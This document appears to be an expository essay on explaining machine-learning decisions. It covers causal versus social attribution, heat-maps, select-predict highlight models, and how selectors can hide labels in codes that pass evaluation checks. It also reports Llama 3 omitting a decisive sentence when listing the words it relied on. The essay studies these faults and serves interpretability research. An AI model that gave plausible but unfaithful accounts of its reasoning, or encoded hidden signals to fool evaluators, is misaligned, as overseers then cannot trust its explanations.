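# Causal and social attribution in explaining machine learning decisions, and why heat-maps lack a clear causal chain

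## The two parts of an explanation: causes and perceived reasons

An explanation of a machine learning decision is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input. Most current models are neural networks, which compute an output from many learned numerical weights, and even their developers cannot read a reason off those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give two cases in which a reason matters: a system that reads a prisoner's court documents and recommends for or against bail, and a program that helps doctors diagnose patients from the text of their records. The court needs to know if the bail system relies on the words "white" or "black", which are strong signs of race.

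### Heat-maps and highlights

Many explanations consist of marks on the input. A *heat-map*, or saliency map, gives each part of the input, such as a word or pixel, a graded score for its importance to the output. Software usually displays these scores as shades of colour. *Feature attribution* is the general name for methods that compute them. A *highlight*, or extractive rationale, marks the words said to matter to the decision, without grading their importance.

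*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contains a made-up film review that can illustrate both: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels this one negative. The table shows a possible heat-map and a possible highlight for that label, with scores chosen for illustration.

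| Word | Heat-map score | Highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.2 | 0 |
| movie | 0.1 | 0 |
| about | 0.0 | 0 |
| the | 0.0 | 0 |
| history | 0.1 | 0 |
| of | 0.0 | 0 |
| Iran | 0.8 | 1 |
| only | 0.3 | 0 |
| disappointed | 0.6 | 1 |
| that | 0.0 | 0 |
| it's | 0.0 | 0 |
| so | 0.1 | 0 |
| short | 0.3 | 0 |

Jacovi and Goldberg write the highlight of an *n*-word text *x* as a list *h* of *n* zeros and ones. Multiplying the two word by word, *h* ⊙ *x*, leaves only the marked words, here "Iran" and "disappointed". A heat-map is a list of *n* real numbers, so it carries more detail. It ranks "Iran" above "disappointed" and gives some weight to "only" and "short". Applying a cut-off turns it into a highlight, and a cut-off of 0.5 produces the one in the table. The marked words in a highlight still form a text, so one can run a model on them and observe its output. Weighting "disappointed"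 by 0.6 does not produce a text, and the meaning of the 0.6 depends on the method that computed it.

### Causal attribution

Jacovi and Goldberg drew on the social sciences, mainly Miller's (2018) survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, to work out what a reader can learn about a model from such marks. The survey covers more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. In it, Miller criticizes AI researchers for relying mostly on their own intuition of what makes a good explanation.

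Miller uses *causal attribution* to mean identifying the causes of an event. For a computer system, this means extracting the *causal chain*, the ordered steps that lead from an input to an output, each affecting the next. Psychologists distinguish several types of causal chain. Jacovi and Goldberg consider only the "unfolding" type, in which each event causes the next and the order cannot change. For example, someone presses a switch, current flows to the lamp, and the lamp lights.

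Most of the theories of causation in the survey rest on counterfactuals. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. On the classic account, C caused E if E would not have occurred without C. Other theories define causes through an *intervention*, which sets one variable to a chosen value to see what changes. In the film review, one could replace "Iran" with "Hawaii" and run the classifier again. If the label flips to positive, the review would have been labelled positive had it been about Hawaii, so the word "Iran" was a cause of the negative label. Nobody can rerun a historical event, so counterfactuals about history remain conjecture. Counterfactuals about a fixed classifier are easier to test, provided that they specify the replacement. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii", "Sweden" or a blank space is a different intervention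 each time and may give a different result.

Miller argues that a causal chain alone is not an explanation. Few lay people could interpret a complete chain, and people rarely want one. They select one or two causes from many. They also ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and the alternative they have in mind is called the *foil*. Miller's running example is a program that identifies arthropods from pictures. If someone asks why it labelled an image "spider" instead of "beetle", the answer can be that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, without mentioning its eyes or wings. A foil is another outcome (a beetle), whereas a counterfactual in theories of causation removes a possible cause (two of the legs), although some authors use one word for both.

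### Social attribution

*Social attribution*, as Miller describes it, is how people perceive and explain the behaviour of others, whatever its real causes. A neuroscientist might trace a woman's trip to the kitchen to signals in her nerves, while her flatmate would say that she was thirsty. The flatmate is using folk psychology, which explains behaviour through beliefs, desires, intentions and character traits. These concepts may not be what actually causes people's behaviour, and Miller remarks that folk psychology describes only "how we think we think". People give reasons for what someone does on purpose but only causes for what someone does by accident, such as a woman's reasons for choosing a book or the causes of a man's fall.

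The classic demonstration is a film of about two and a half minutes. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made it by moving cardboard shapes across a lit glass plate and photographing them frame by frame. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around, into and out of a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. They showed the film to 34 women students and told them only to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once referred to the large triangle as "he". All the others described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and nineteen told a connected story.

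A second group of 36 students were told to treat the shapes as people. Half of them saw two men fighting over a woman. Of the 36, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again reported human actions, but their stories agreed much less. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill; in another, it was a father quarrelling with his wife over their child.

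Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, qualify the common claim that the film proves people project intentions onto anything that moves. They quote Heider's autobiography, which says he planned the film as a story about a pair of lovers or friends and a bully who intrudes on them. The first two groups were therefore partly understanding a message he had put in the film. The backward film is better evidence of projection because nobody had written its plot. *When shapes are more than shapes* reviews later experiments that also support projection, in which motion alone made objects look like living agents.

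Jacovi and Goldberg consider it clear that people treat a model's decisions the same way. The film alone cannot establish this, because coloured words on a page do not move like the figures in the film. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) offer more direct support in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They cite a study in which even computer-science students with training in AI ascribed human-like thinking to AI systems, and they note that a reader may take marked text as a summary, definitions or passages someone wanted to look into later.

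### The translator that "believes" doctors are men

A user who sees a translation system repeatedly render "doctor" as masculine may attribute to it the belief that all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg use this as their example of social attribution to a model, because the system has no explicit set of beliefs. They took the behaviour from *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019), which tested six systems on translating 3,888 English sentences into languages that mark gender on nouns. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, but a biased Spanish translation makes the doctor a man ("el doctor") and the nurse a woman ("la enfermera"). Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1% of the Spanish cases, and did much better when the person's gender fitted the stereotype for the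 job.

Stanovsky and colleagues then changed the input by putting "handsome" before the male characters and "pretty" before the female ones. Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose to 63.5%. In one English sentence that refers to a baker as "she", the translation changed from "el panadero" to "la panadera bonita".

This is a limited causal attribution, because it shows that one adjective can change the output but doesn't show the steps in between. "The system believes that bakers are men" is a social attribution, and it fits the result poorly, because a person with that belief would be unlikely to give it up on hearing that the baker was pretty. Stanovsky and colleagues describe the effect as a mixing of signals, in which the job title pushes the translation toward one gender and the adjective pushes it toward the other.

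More recent work has found the same preference for masculine forms where the source text leaves gender open. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama2 and TowerBase chose masculine forms about 85% of the time. A version of Tower trained to follow instructions used feminine forms more often, about 25% of the time. *ConGA* (2026) reports a masculine default in both models it covers. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) attributes the exaggerated preference to the training data, where masculine forms are more frequent and also serve as the grammatical default, and neither cause involves an opinion about doctors.

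### Whose attribution it is

Earlier psychologists separated the two kinds of attribution less sharply. Heider and Simmel used the word "attribution" both for seeing a shape as the origin of a movement and for seeing a motive behind it. According to Malle and Ickes, Heider later distinguished asking why someone succeeded or failed, which calls for causes, from asking why someone did something, which calls for motives. In both cases an observer supplies the answer and can be wrong. Macmillan's *4.2 Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, a textbook chapter, likewise defines a causal attribution as the explanation people use for what caused an event.

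Jacovi and Goldberg instead tie causal attribution to the machine. They use the term for an account of the chain of causes that produced the model's output, which is accurate or inaccurate depending on what the model computed. They narrow social attribution to intent, meaning the beliefs, goals or reasons that people ascribe to whoever or whatever made the decision. They give less attention to character traits, social norms and the behaviour of groups, which take up a good part of Miller's chapter on the subject. The pairing of causal attribution with intent is also largely their own. Miller divides explanation into a cognitive process, its product and a social exchange, not into causes and intent.

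The narrower terms suit machines better than the broad ones. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's computation, so a causal attribution has a right answer, even if nobody has found it yet. The intent people ascribe to the model is a fact about those people, and researchers have to run experiments with readers to discover it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately describes the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg equate faithfulness with accurate causal attribution. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

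Wiegreffe and Pinter use a weather forecast to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An AI system predicts rain, and it might explain this by atmospheric pressure and cloud formations or by the anger of the god of thunder. If the system really did base its forecasts on the god, the explanation from air pressure would be plausible but false. The designer would badly need to know the faithful explanation, even though it is implausible.

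Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those that people marked on the same texts, or by asking people what they think of the model's highlights. A good result on either measure does not show how the model reached its decision. For example, most people would probably mark "disappointed" in the film review, whether or not the classifier relied on "Iran".

Researchers disagree about whether designers should aim for plausibility. Miller accepts that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the goal is to win a user's trust. Jacovi and Goldberg object that the person asking wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded of it, and that a convincing story about a wrong decision makes an innocent mistake closer to a lie. Their objection seems the stronger argument for bail and diagnosis, because a judge, for example, has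 less reason to look further after hearing a persuasive but false account than after hearing none.

To judge whether an explanation is faithful, one has to know what it means. "The current lit the lamp" is a definite causal claim, but a score of 0.8 on "Iran" is not yet one. It might mean that the label would have changed without the word, that the word had that much weight at some intermediate step, or something else. Several studies had cast doubt on the faithfulness of heat-maps by 2020. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this a natural outcome, because researchers had never worked out a causal chain in which a heat-map plays a part in the decision. They added that the same gap makes it difficult to discuss what intent people ascribe based on a heat-map. In its strongest form, the thesis is that without an agreed causal role for heat-maps, nobody can settle how accurate they are or whether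 the intent people read into them is right.

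## Highlight models: a known causal chain that still misleads

Some text classifiers, known as *select-predict* models, first highlight some words and then compute the label from those words alone. The highlight therefore has a definite place in the causal chain. Researchers accepted these highlights as faithful because the highlighted words are provably the only input to the final step. In a case study of these models, Jacovi and Goldberg found that the highlights can mislead even though the causal chain is known.

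### How select-predict works

A select-predict model has two parts, usually both neural networks. The *selector*, *m*ₛ, reads the full text *x* and outputs a highlight. The *predictor*, *m*ₚ, computes the label from the marked words, *m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*. The whole model is

*m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ(*m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

For the film review about Iran, the selector might mark only "disappointed". The predictor would then output "negative" or "positive" from that one word, without access to the other twelve.

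Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design. Their training data contained texts and labels but no highlights, so the selector had to learn what to mark from its effect on the predictor. They wanted highlights that were short and coherent but still sufficient for the prediction. Training therefore rewards correct labels and penalizes long or scattered highlights. Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), used this version of the penalty for a text of *n* words:

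λ₁ max(0, |*h*|/*n* − *d*) + λ₂ Σ|*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁|/(*n* − 1)

The first term applies only when the share of marked words, |*h*|/*n*, exceeds a chosen limit *d*. The second counts how often the highlight switches between marked and unmarked words, which favours unbroken phrases. The two λs set the weight of each term.

Such models are awkward to train because a word is either marked or not. A slight change to the selector's weights usually leaves the highlight unchanged, which gives standard training methods no signal for improving the selector. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, which samples highlights at random and makes the successful ones more likely. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced it with a technique that lets the training signal pass through the sampling step. Jain and colleagues avoided the problem with FRESH, which trains the selector first and the predictor afterwards.

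"Faithful by construction" means that unmarked words are guaranteed not to take part in the final prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three ways people might rely on this guarantee. Someone disputing a decision could object that the model ignored an important passage, or that the marked passage supports a different label. A developer could find out whether an error arose in the selection or in the prediction. A user who wants advice could lose trust in a model that marks mostly punctuation. All three assume that the label follows from what the marked words mean. The guarantee covers only which words reach the predictor, not why the selector marked them or what information the predictor extracts from them.

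### Labels hidden in the marking

Suppose a selector works out the label by itself, then marks words near the beginning of the text for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor can infer the label from the position of the marks and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*, meaning one that carries information in a way its readers would not expect.

The position of the marks is only one possible code. The selector could mark commas for one class and full stops for another, or pass on different numbers of capital letters. It could also mark nothing informative for one class, which the predictor then outputs by default. The training objective discourages none of this, because it rewards a code that produces correct labels as much as an informative phrase.

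To test whether trained models allow such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg took the highlights of three select-predict models and removed the words, keeping only the zeros and ones. They then trained a separate neural network to predict each model's decision from this pattern. The table gives the percentage of decisions the network predicted correctly. A dash means that training did not converge.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
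|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec (electronics reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

Almost all the results are above chance, but the margins vary widely. On IMDB, the pattern alone was enough to predict 69.1% of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model, while on Evidence Inference it gave almost no information about them.

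In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in the marked text. They counted its commas, full stops, dashes, brackets, capital letters and a few other features, including its length, and trained a small network to predict the model's decision from these counts. They then did the same with the full text. The highlights gave better predictions in every case, by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points. On IMDB, for instance, accuracy was 51.2% with the full text and 57.8% with the highlights from Lei and colleagues' model. Selecting words had made punctuation and length more informative about the label than in the original reviews.

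As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, the two experiments show only that a predictor could have used a code, not that one did. The pattern can also carry information without a code. If negative reviews tend to put their verdict in the last sentence, a selector that marks verdicts will mark the end of negative reviews more often. The chance figures are one divided by the number of classes, so a model that outputs one label much more often than the others would be easier to guess than they suggest.

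### "Iran" and "disappointed"

A highlight can mislead without any code. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example, the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and the model wrongly labels the review negative. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". But people would avoid citing a country's name as their reason for calling a review negative, so learning to imitate them pushes the selector to mark "disappointed" instead.

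Suppose, for example, that 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, rising to 90% among those that also mention Iran. If the selector passes only "disappointed" to the predictor from every review that contains it, the predictor can be right about only 60% of them. If the selector instead passes the word only from reviews that also mention Iran, 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives it are negative. The predictor then learns to treat "disappointed" as strong evidence of a negative review, although the extra certainty comes from "Iran", which it never receives.

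The highlight correctly shows the predictor's input but misrepresents the cause of the label. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label to positive, because the selector would no longer mark "disappointed". Someone who saw only the highlight would conclude that the model had made an innocent mistake by putting too much weight on "disappointed". In this failure, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the *dominant selector*, a hidden first prediction determines the outcome, so the apparent select-predict process is actually predict-select-predict.

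The other example is a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder, which two models both label positive. One highlights only the word "nice", which largely determines the predictor's output, so the selector must have in effect made the decision, for reasons the highlight doesn't show. The other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. If a customer claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, the first highlight cannot confirm or refute the claim. The second seems a safer basis for checking it, but only if its selector summarized the review without first settling on a label. Both examples are thought experiments with fictional models, so they show that the design allows the selector to dominate the decision, but not how often training produces such a selector.

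### Lower accuracy

Select-predict models also tend to make more errors than models that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled 25 comparisons across nine datasets, partly from earlier papers, each between a select-predict model and a full-text model of equivalent architecture. The median increase in errors was 20%, and the range was zero to 199%. The largest increase was for the method of Bastings and colleagues on AG News, which made almost three times as many errors as the full-text model. The architectures differ between comparisons, so the figures do not show which method is best.

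Some loss is unsurprising because the predictor receives less text. But people can point to the passages that support their decision without making worse decisions, because they read the whole text first. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the models' losses to selectors that act as imperfect summarizers. They add that some tasks, such as judging whether two statements agree, cannot be done from a summary.

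### Classifying digits from one pixel

The clearest evidence that selectors pass on hidden labels comes from images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. L2X, a 2018 method, trains a selector and a predictor together to find the important parts of an input. When L2X could select only one pixel per image, its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a model given all 784 pixels.

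The brightness of a single pixel is not enough to distinguish ten digits. The selector itself had classified the image and encoded the result in its choice of pixel, so that a pixel in one position might mean "three".

Jethani and colleagues proved that training of this kind favours such codes. They showed that the best possible solution selects at most one feature per input when the input fully determines the label, the number of classes *K* is no larger than the number of features *D*, and the training objective includes a penalty that grows with each selected feature. To tell the predictor which class is correct, the selector needs *K* distinct patterns. Marking at most one feature gives it *D* + 1 patterns, one for each feature and one for marking nothing, which is enough. Marking more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

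A selector needs only ten messages to encode the MNIST label, and choosing at most one pixel gives it 785. Allowing a second pixel adds over 300,000 more, so the selector could also convey how certain the label is, a case that Jethani and colleagues cover in a further lemma. L2X uses a fixed limit on the number of selected features instead of a growing penalty, so the lemma applies to it only when the limit is set as low as accuracy allows. The researchers arrived at one pixel this way, by trying several limits and keeping the smallest that reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points.

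They also proved that selectors trained this way leave out what they call *control flow* features, which determine which other features matter. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, a doctor should look at images of the heart. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can check the troponin level and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can infer whether the level was normal from the type of image it receives, so the explanation omits a measurement that mattered for every patient. In simulated data with a known control flow feature, L2X and two similar methods selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

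### The EVAL-X check and how to pass it

Training a fresh model on the selected features and measuring how well it predicts does not expose a code, because the fresh model can learn the code too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection to evaluations that retrain a model on altered inputs. These evaluations can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

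Jethani and colleagues' solution, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. Each feature has an even chance of being hidden, regardless of the image or its label, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information and the evaluator has to learn from the visible values. The researchers then give it the features that a selector chose. If accuracy collapses, the original predictor must have used something other than those features' values.

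With L2X's single pixels, the evaluator identified 11.4% of the digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing. For INVASE, which also trains both parts together, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks, as the evaluator does, and so cannot learn a code from the selector. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether each selection contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57. The ranking measures how useful the marked regions look to experts, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

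A good EVAL-X score does not rule out encoding. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, passed the EVAL-X check with two simple schemes on a film-review dataset. The first takes a model's predicted label and marks the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. It uses no information about which words the model relied on. With ten marked words, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, against 92.5% for the model itself, so the scheme escaped detection, which Hsia and colleagues defined as a 10% drop. With one marked word, accuracy was only 61.5%, so EVAL-X did detect the scheme.

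The second scheme searches the review for any word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. With direct access to the evaluator, it can get a perfect score by highlighting one word. Without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator and combined their votes, and highlights of 50 words or more passed.

The words marked by the first scheme do predict the label. In a negative review, "dreadful" is evidence that the review is negative, so highlighting it deserves a good score from EVAL-X. But the score cannot show that the model relied on "dreadful". A faithful explanation has to describe how the model arrived at the label, and EVAL-X tests only whether the marked features justify it.

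### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the problem a general definition. Let *v* be the set of positions that the selector marks, *a* the values at those positions, and *E*ᵥ a variable that equals 1 when the selector marks exactly *v*. An explanation method *encodes* if, for some selections that occur with more than zero probability, the label *y* still depends on *E*ᵥ once the values are known. For those selections,

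P(*y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*, *E*ᵥ = 1) ≠ P(*y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*)

In other words, the selector's choice of these features gives information about the label beyond what the features themselves give. The definition covers both the single pixel and the film review. With the invented numbers above, a review containing "disappointed" has a 60% chance of being negative, but the chance is 90% if the selector *marked* that word.

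Puli and colleagues proved that the highest possible EVAL-X score belongs to an explanation that does not encode, but this guarantee can fail when the explanation has to be short. Their example has three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* with 90% probability, and otherwise it equals *b* with 90% probability. A selector that may mark only one flip can look at *c* and mark whichever of the other two is relevant. This encodes, because *a* alone predicts the label 70% of the time, but knowing that the selector marked *a* raises this to 90%. Always marking *c* would not encode, but *c* alone is useless for prediction, so EVAL-X scores the encoding selector higher.

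Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score in proportion to how much the choice of features reveals about the label. If the penalty is large enough and the estimates are accurate, every encoding method scores below every method that does not encode. The new score exposed a weakness in REAL-X. In one test, each image had two coloured patches and two patches showing a cat or a dog, and the colour controlled which animal determined the label. REAL-X could select only one patch and marked the relevant animal on every image, so readers of the explanation would never learn that the colour controlled the selection. This closely resembles the "Iran" case, but in a trained model.

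Puli and colleagues found the same omission in Llama 3, a general-purpose language model. They gave it short texts such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In other texts, the last sentence was an instruction to swap the two adjectives. Llama 3 had to identify the sentiment about the movie and list every word it had used to decide. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but left out the last sentence, without which nobody could know which adjective applied. Llama 3 has no separate predictor that receives only the listed words, so its lists lack even select-predict's guarantee that the prediction used only those words.

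### Correlations created by selection

Selection itself can create a hidden code by making a meaningless pattern predict the label, even without biased data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, using beer reviews labelled by what the reviewer thought of the aroma. They trained a selector only to mark about 10% of each text, with no reward for helping the predictor, and its selections were effectively random. A predictor trained on these selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to a predictor trained on the full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate when given the same selections.

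They concluded that the selections contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to use meaningless patterns. The 58% may understate how much sentiment the selections contained, because the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments. The predictor with 95% accuracy also did poorly on reviews outside the training set, which Liu and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The experiment therefore mainly shows how readily a predictor learns accidental patterns. These patterns are more dangerous in ordinary training, where the predictor's success also determines what the selector learns to mark.

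Full stops appear in positive and negative reviews alike. In the original data, a full stop is independent of the label, so P(*Y* | *T*) = P(*Y*), where *T* is the pattern and *Y* the label. But the predictor receives only what a particular selector *g* passes on, so it learns P(*Y* | *T*, *g*). If *g* happens to mark full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, a marked full stop becomes a sign of a positive review. The predictor learns this, training rewards the selector for marking full stops in positive reviews, and the correlation grows. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit they picked for effect, the selector marked a single full stop in a beer review and the predictor correctly output "positive".

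Highlights can be more misleading when the network is more powerful. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared select-predict models built on BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, with models built on simpler networks. The study counted cases in which the label was correct, the highlight covered at most a fifth of the words that people had marked, and at least 30% of the highlight was punctuation or function words such as articles and prepositions. With BERT, 47.7% of the test reviews met all three conditions, a much higher rate than with the simpler network. Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to BERT's internal representations of the words in a sentence, which are so similar that the selector has trouble distinguishing informative words from meaningless ones.

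Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a third network, the *attacker*, which searches each text for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can make it mislabel a negative review by marking a full stop. The predictor then trains to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker marks, which removes the reward for using the code. The two steps alternate throughout training.

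The attacker may mark real evidence, such as a sentence of praise in a mostly negative review. Liu and colleagues argue that this will not teach the predictor to ignore praise, because praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case it is equally common, and the predictor receives a target of 1 from the positive reviews and 0.5 from the attacker. It then settles at 0.75, which still favours "positive".

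The remedy worked fairly well. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's highlights and human ones using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both missing and superfluous words. Compared with the standard select-predict model, the score improved by 0.9 to 9.0 points across all nine beer-review settings. On hotel reviews about service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model but only around 50% of the time against the new one, no better than guessing between two labels.

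The fall in the success rate is the more relevant evidence because it reflects what the predictor responds to, although it covers only codes that this attacker could find. The overlap score measures plausibility and would not expose a dominant selector. In the film review, most people would highlight "disappointed", so a model that labelled the review negative because of "Iran" but highlighted "disappointed" could still get a perfect overlap score. Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps, so that the model classifies the full text before it highlights anything.

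## Matching the causal chain to what people expect

This proposal requires more than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *human-aligned* if the model also behaves as people assume when they see the explanation, and they call the combination *aligned faithfulness*. A select-predict highlight is faithful because the marked words are the predictor's only input, but it is misaligned if readers take those words for a summary while the selector uses them to pass a label to the predictor.

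Matching the causal chain to what people expect limits what each step may do. If readers expect a summary, the selector must not choose words to produce a particular label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers control the causal chain but not how people interpret it. Developers should therefore first work out what people expect, then build the model to fit. These expectations depend on the task and on why the reader wants the explanation.

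### Modules that do not do what their names say

Jacovi and Goldberg developed the idea partly in response to a finding about neural module networks. These models turn a sentence into a short program whose steps are small neural networks, called modules. To check the statement "All the dogs are black" against a pair of images, the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

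The *find* module should locate every dog, *filter* should keep only the black ones, and *count* should count each group. The statement is true if the two numbers are equal.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules do these jobs. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should output. The researchers measured the overlap with the modules' actual output as an F1 score from 0 to 1. The most accurate modular network judged 71.2% of statements correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from boxes proposed by a separate object detector. In one case, *find* missed one of the dogs because it was also performing the function of *filter*. In another, *find* output meaningless probabilities for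 most boxes, yet *count* correctly answered three. This version of *count* was a flexible network with access to the image's visual features, so it could perform the other modules' tasks itself.

Three changes raised the score to 0.47 but lowered accuracy to 68.7%. The researchers removed *count*'s access to the visual features and trained *find* and *filter* on labelled boxes beforehand. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, so *find[car]* could not search for red cars just because the sentence mentioned them.

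Subramanian and colleagues called the original networks unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call the fault misalignment, because the program gives the correct order of computation but the module names create false expectations. One could reply that the names are part of the explanation, so a wrong name makes it inaccurate. For modules, then, the disagreement is largely about words. Alignment is a more useful concept for highlights, which have no names. Readers have to guess what the selector was doing, and they can guess wrong even though the explanation contains no false statement.

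### Eight claims about a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone might attach to a highlight. They group the first six into two readings, summary and evidence, and consider the last two unlikely to occur to anyone. For each claim, the table gives the reason select-predict doesn't guarantee it.

| | Claim | Reading | Why select-predict does not guarantee it |
|---|---|---|---|
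| 1 | The marked text supports the decision | Evidence | The selector may mark commas as a code |
| 2 | The selector marked the text after the decision | Evidence | The intended order is the reverse |
| 3 | The marked text is sufficient for the decision | Both | The words may be sufficient only because the selector's choice of them reveals the label |
| 4 | The selector marked the text irrespective of the decision | Summary | The selector may choose words that will produce a certain label |
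| 5 | The selector marked the text before the decision | Summary | The selector may make a hidden decision first |
| 6 | The marked text includes all the information behind the decision | Summary | "Iran" may determine the label but stay unmarked |
| 7 | The pattern of marks alone is sufficient for the predictor | Neither | Some models may use such a code, but others rely on the words |
| 8 | The marked text explains nothing | Neither | Some highlights are informative |

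Someone summarizing a text shortens it without knowing what decision the summary will be used for, while someone giving evidence has already decided and points to supporting passages, though other passages may have mattered too. Although the marked words look the same in either case, a highlight cannot be both a summary and evidence, because the selector would have to mark the words both before and after the decision.

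Jacovi and Goldberg say that select-predict, when it works as intended, is incompatible with the claim that the marked text supports the decision. This seems too strong, because a selector can mark "disappointed" before any decision is made, and the word still supports a negative label. The design just doesn't ensure that the marked text supports the decision.

Sufficiency is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The marked text is always literally sufficient, because the predictor has no other input. But most readers would understand sufficiency as a claim about what the words mean. In the film review, "disappointed" does not by itself justify the predictor's confidence, which comes partly from the selector's choice to mark that word.

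A select-predict model could produce genuine summaries if its selector had no information about the final task. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this hard to achieve and said no model had yet done it.

### Plausibility as a goal

Most codes look odd to people, who would not accept a highlighted comma as a reason for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg reject the obvious remedy of training models to produce highlights that people find convincing. They object on ethical grounds, because they consider a persuasive account of a wrong decision close to a lie.

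The argument starts from the purposes of explanation in Miller's survey. People use explanations to improve their own understanding, to check someone else's, to correct it, to assign blame and to persuade. Only persuasion requires a convincing explanation, and persuasion serves the explainer. A model trained to give plausible explanations therefore has a different goal from its user.

"Lying" is a social attribution because it implies an intent to deceive, but the argument does not depend on that intent. Training for plausibility rewards convincing highlights equally for wrong and right decisions, so the highlights no longer help the reader tell the two apart. The highlight of "disappointed" in the film review is an example.

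A faithful explanation can also get a low plausibility score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that models may decide in ways quite unlike people, for instance from textures in an image. By contrast, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers are often highly plausible, partly because of how researchers measure plausibility. Comparing them with a single human explanation also ignores that several explanations may be valid.

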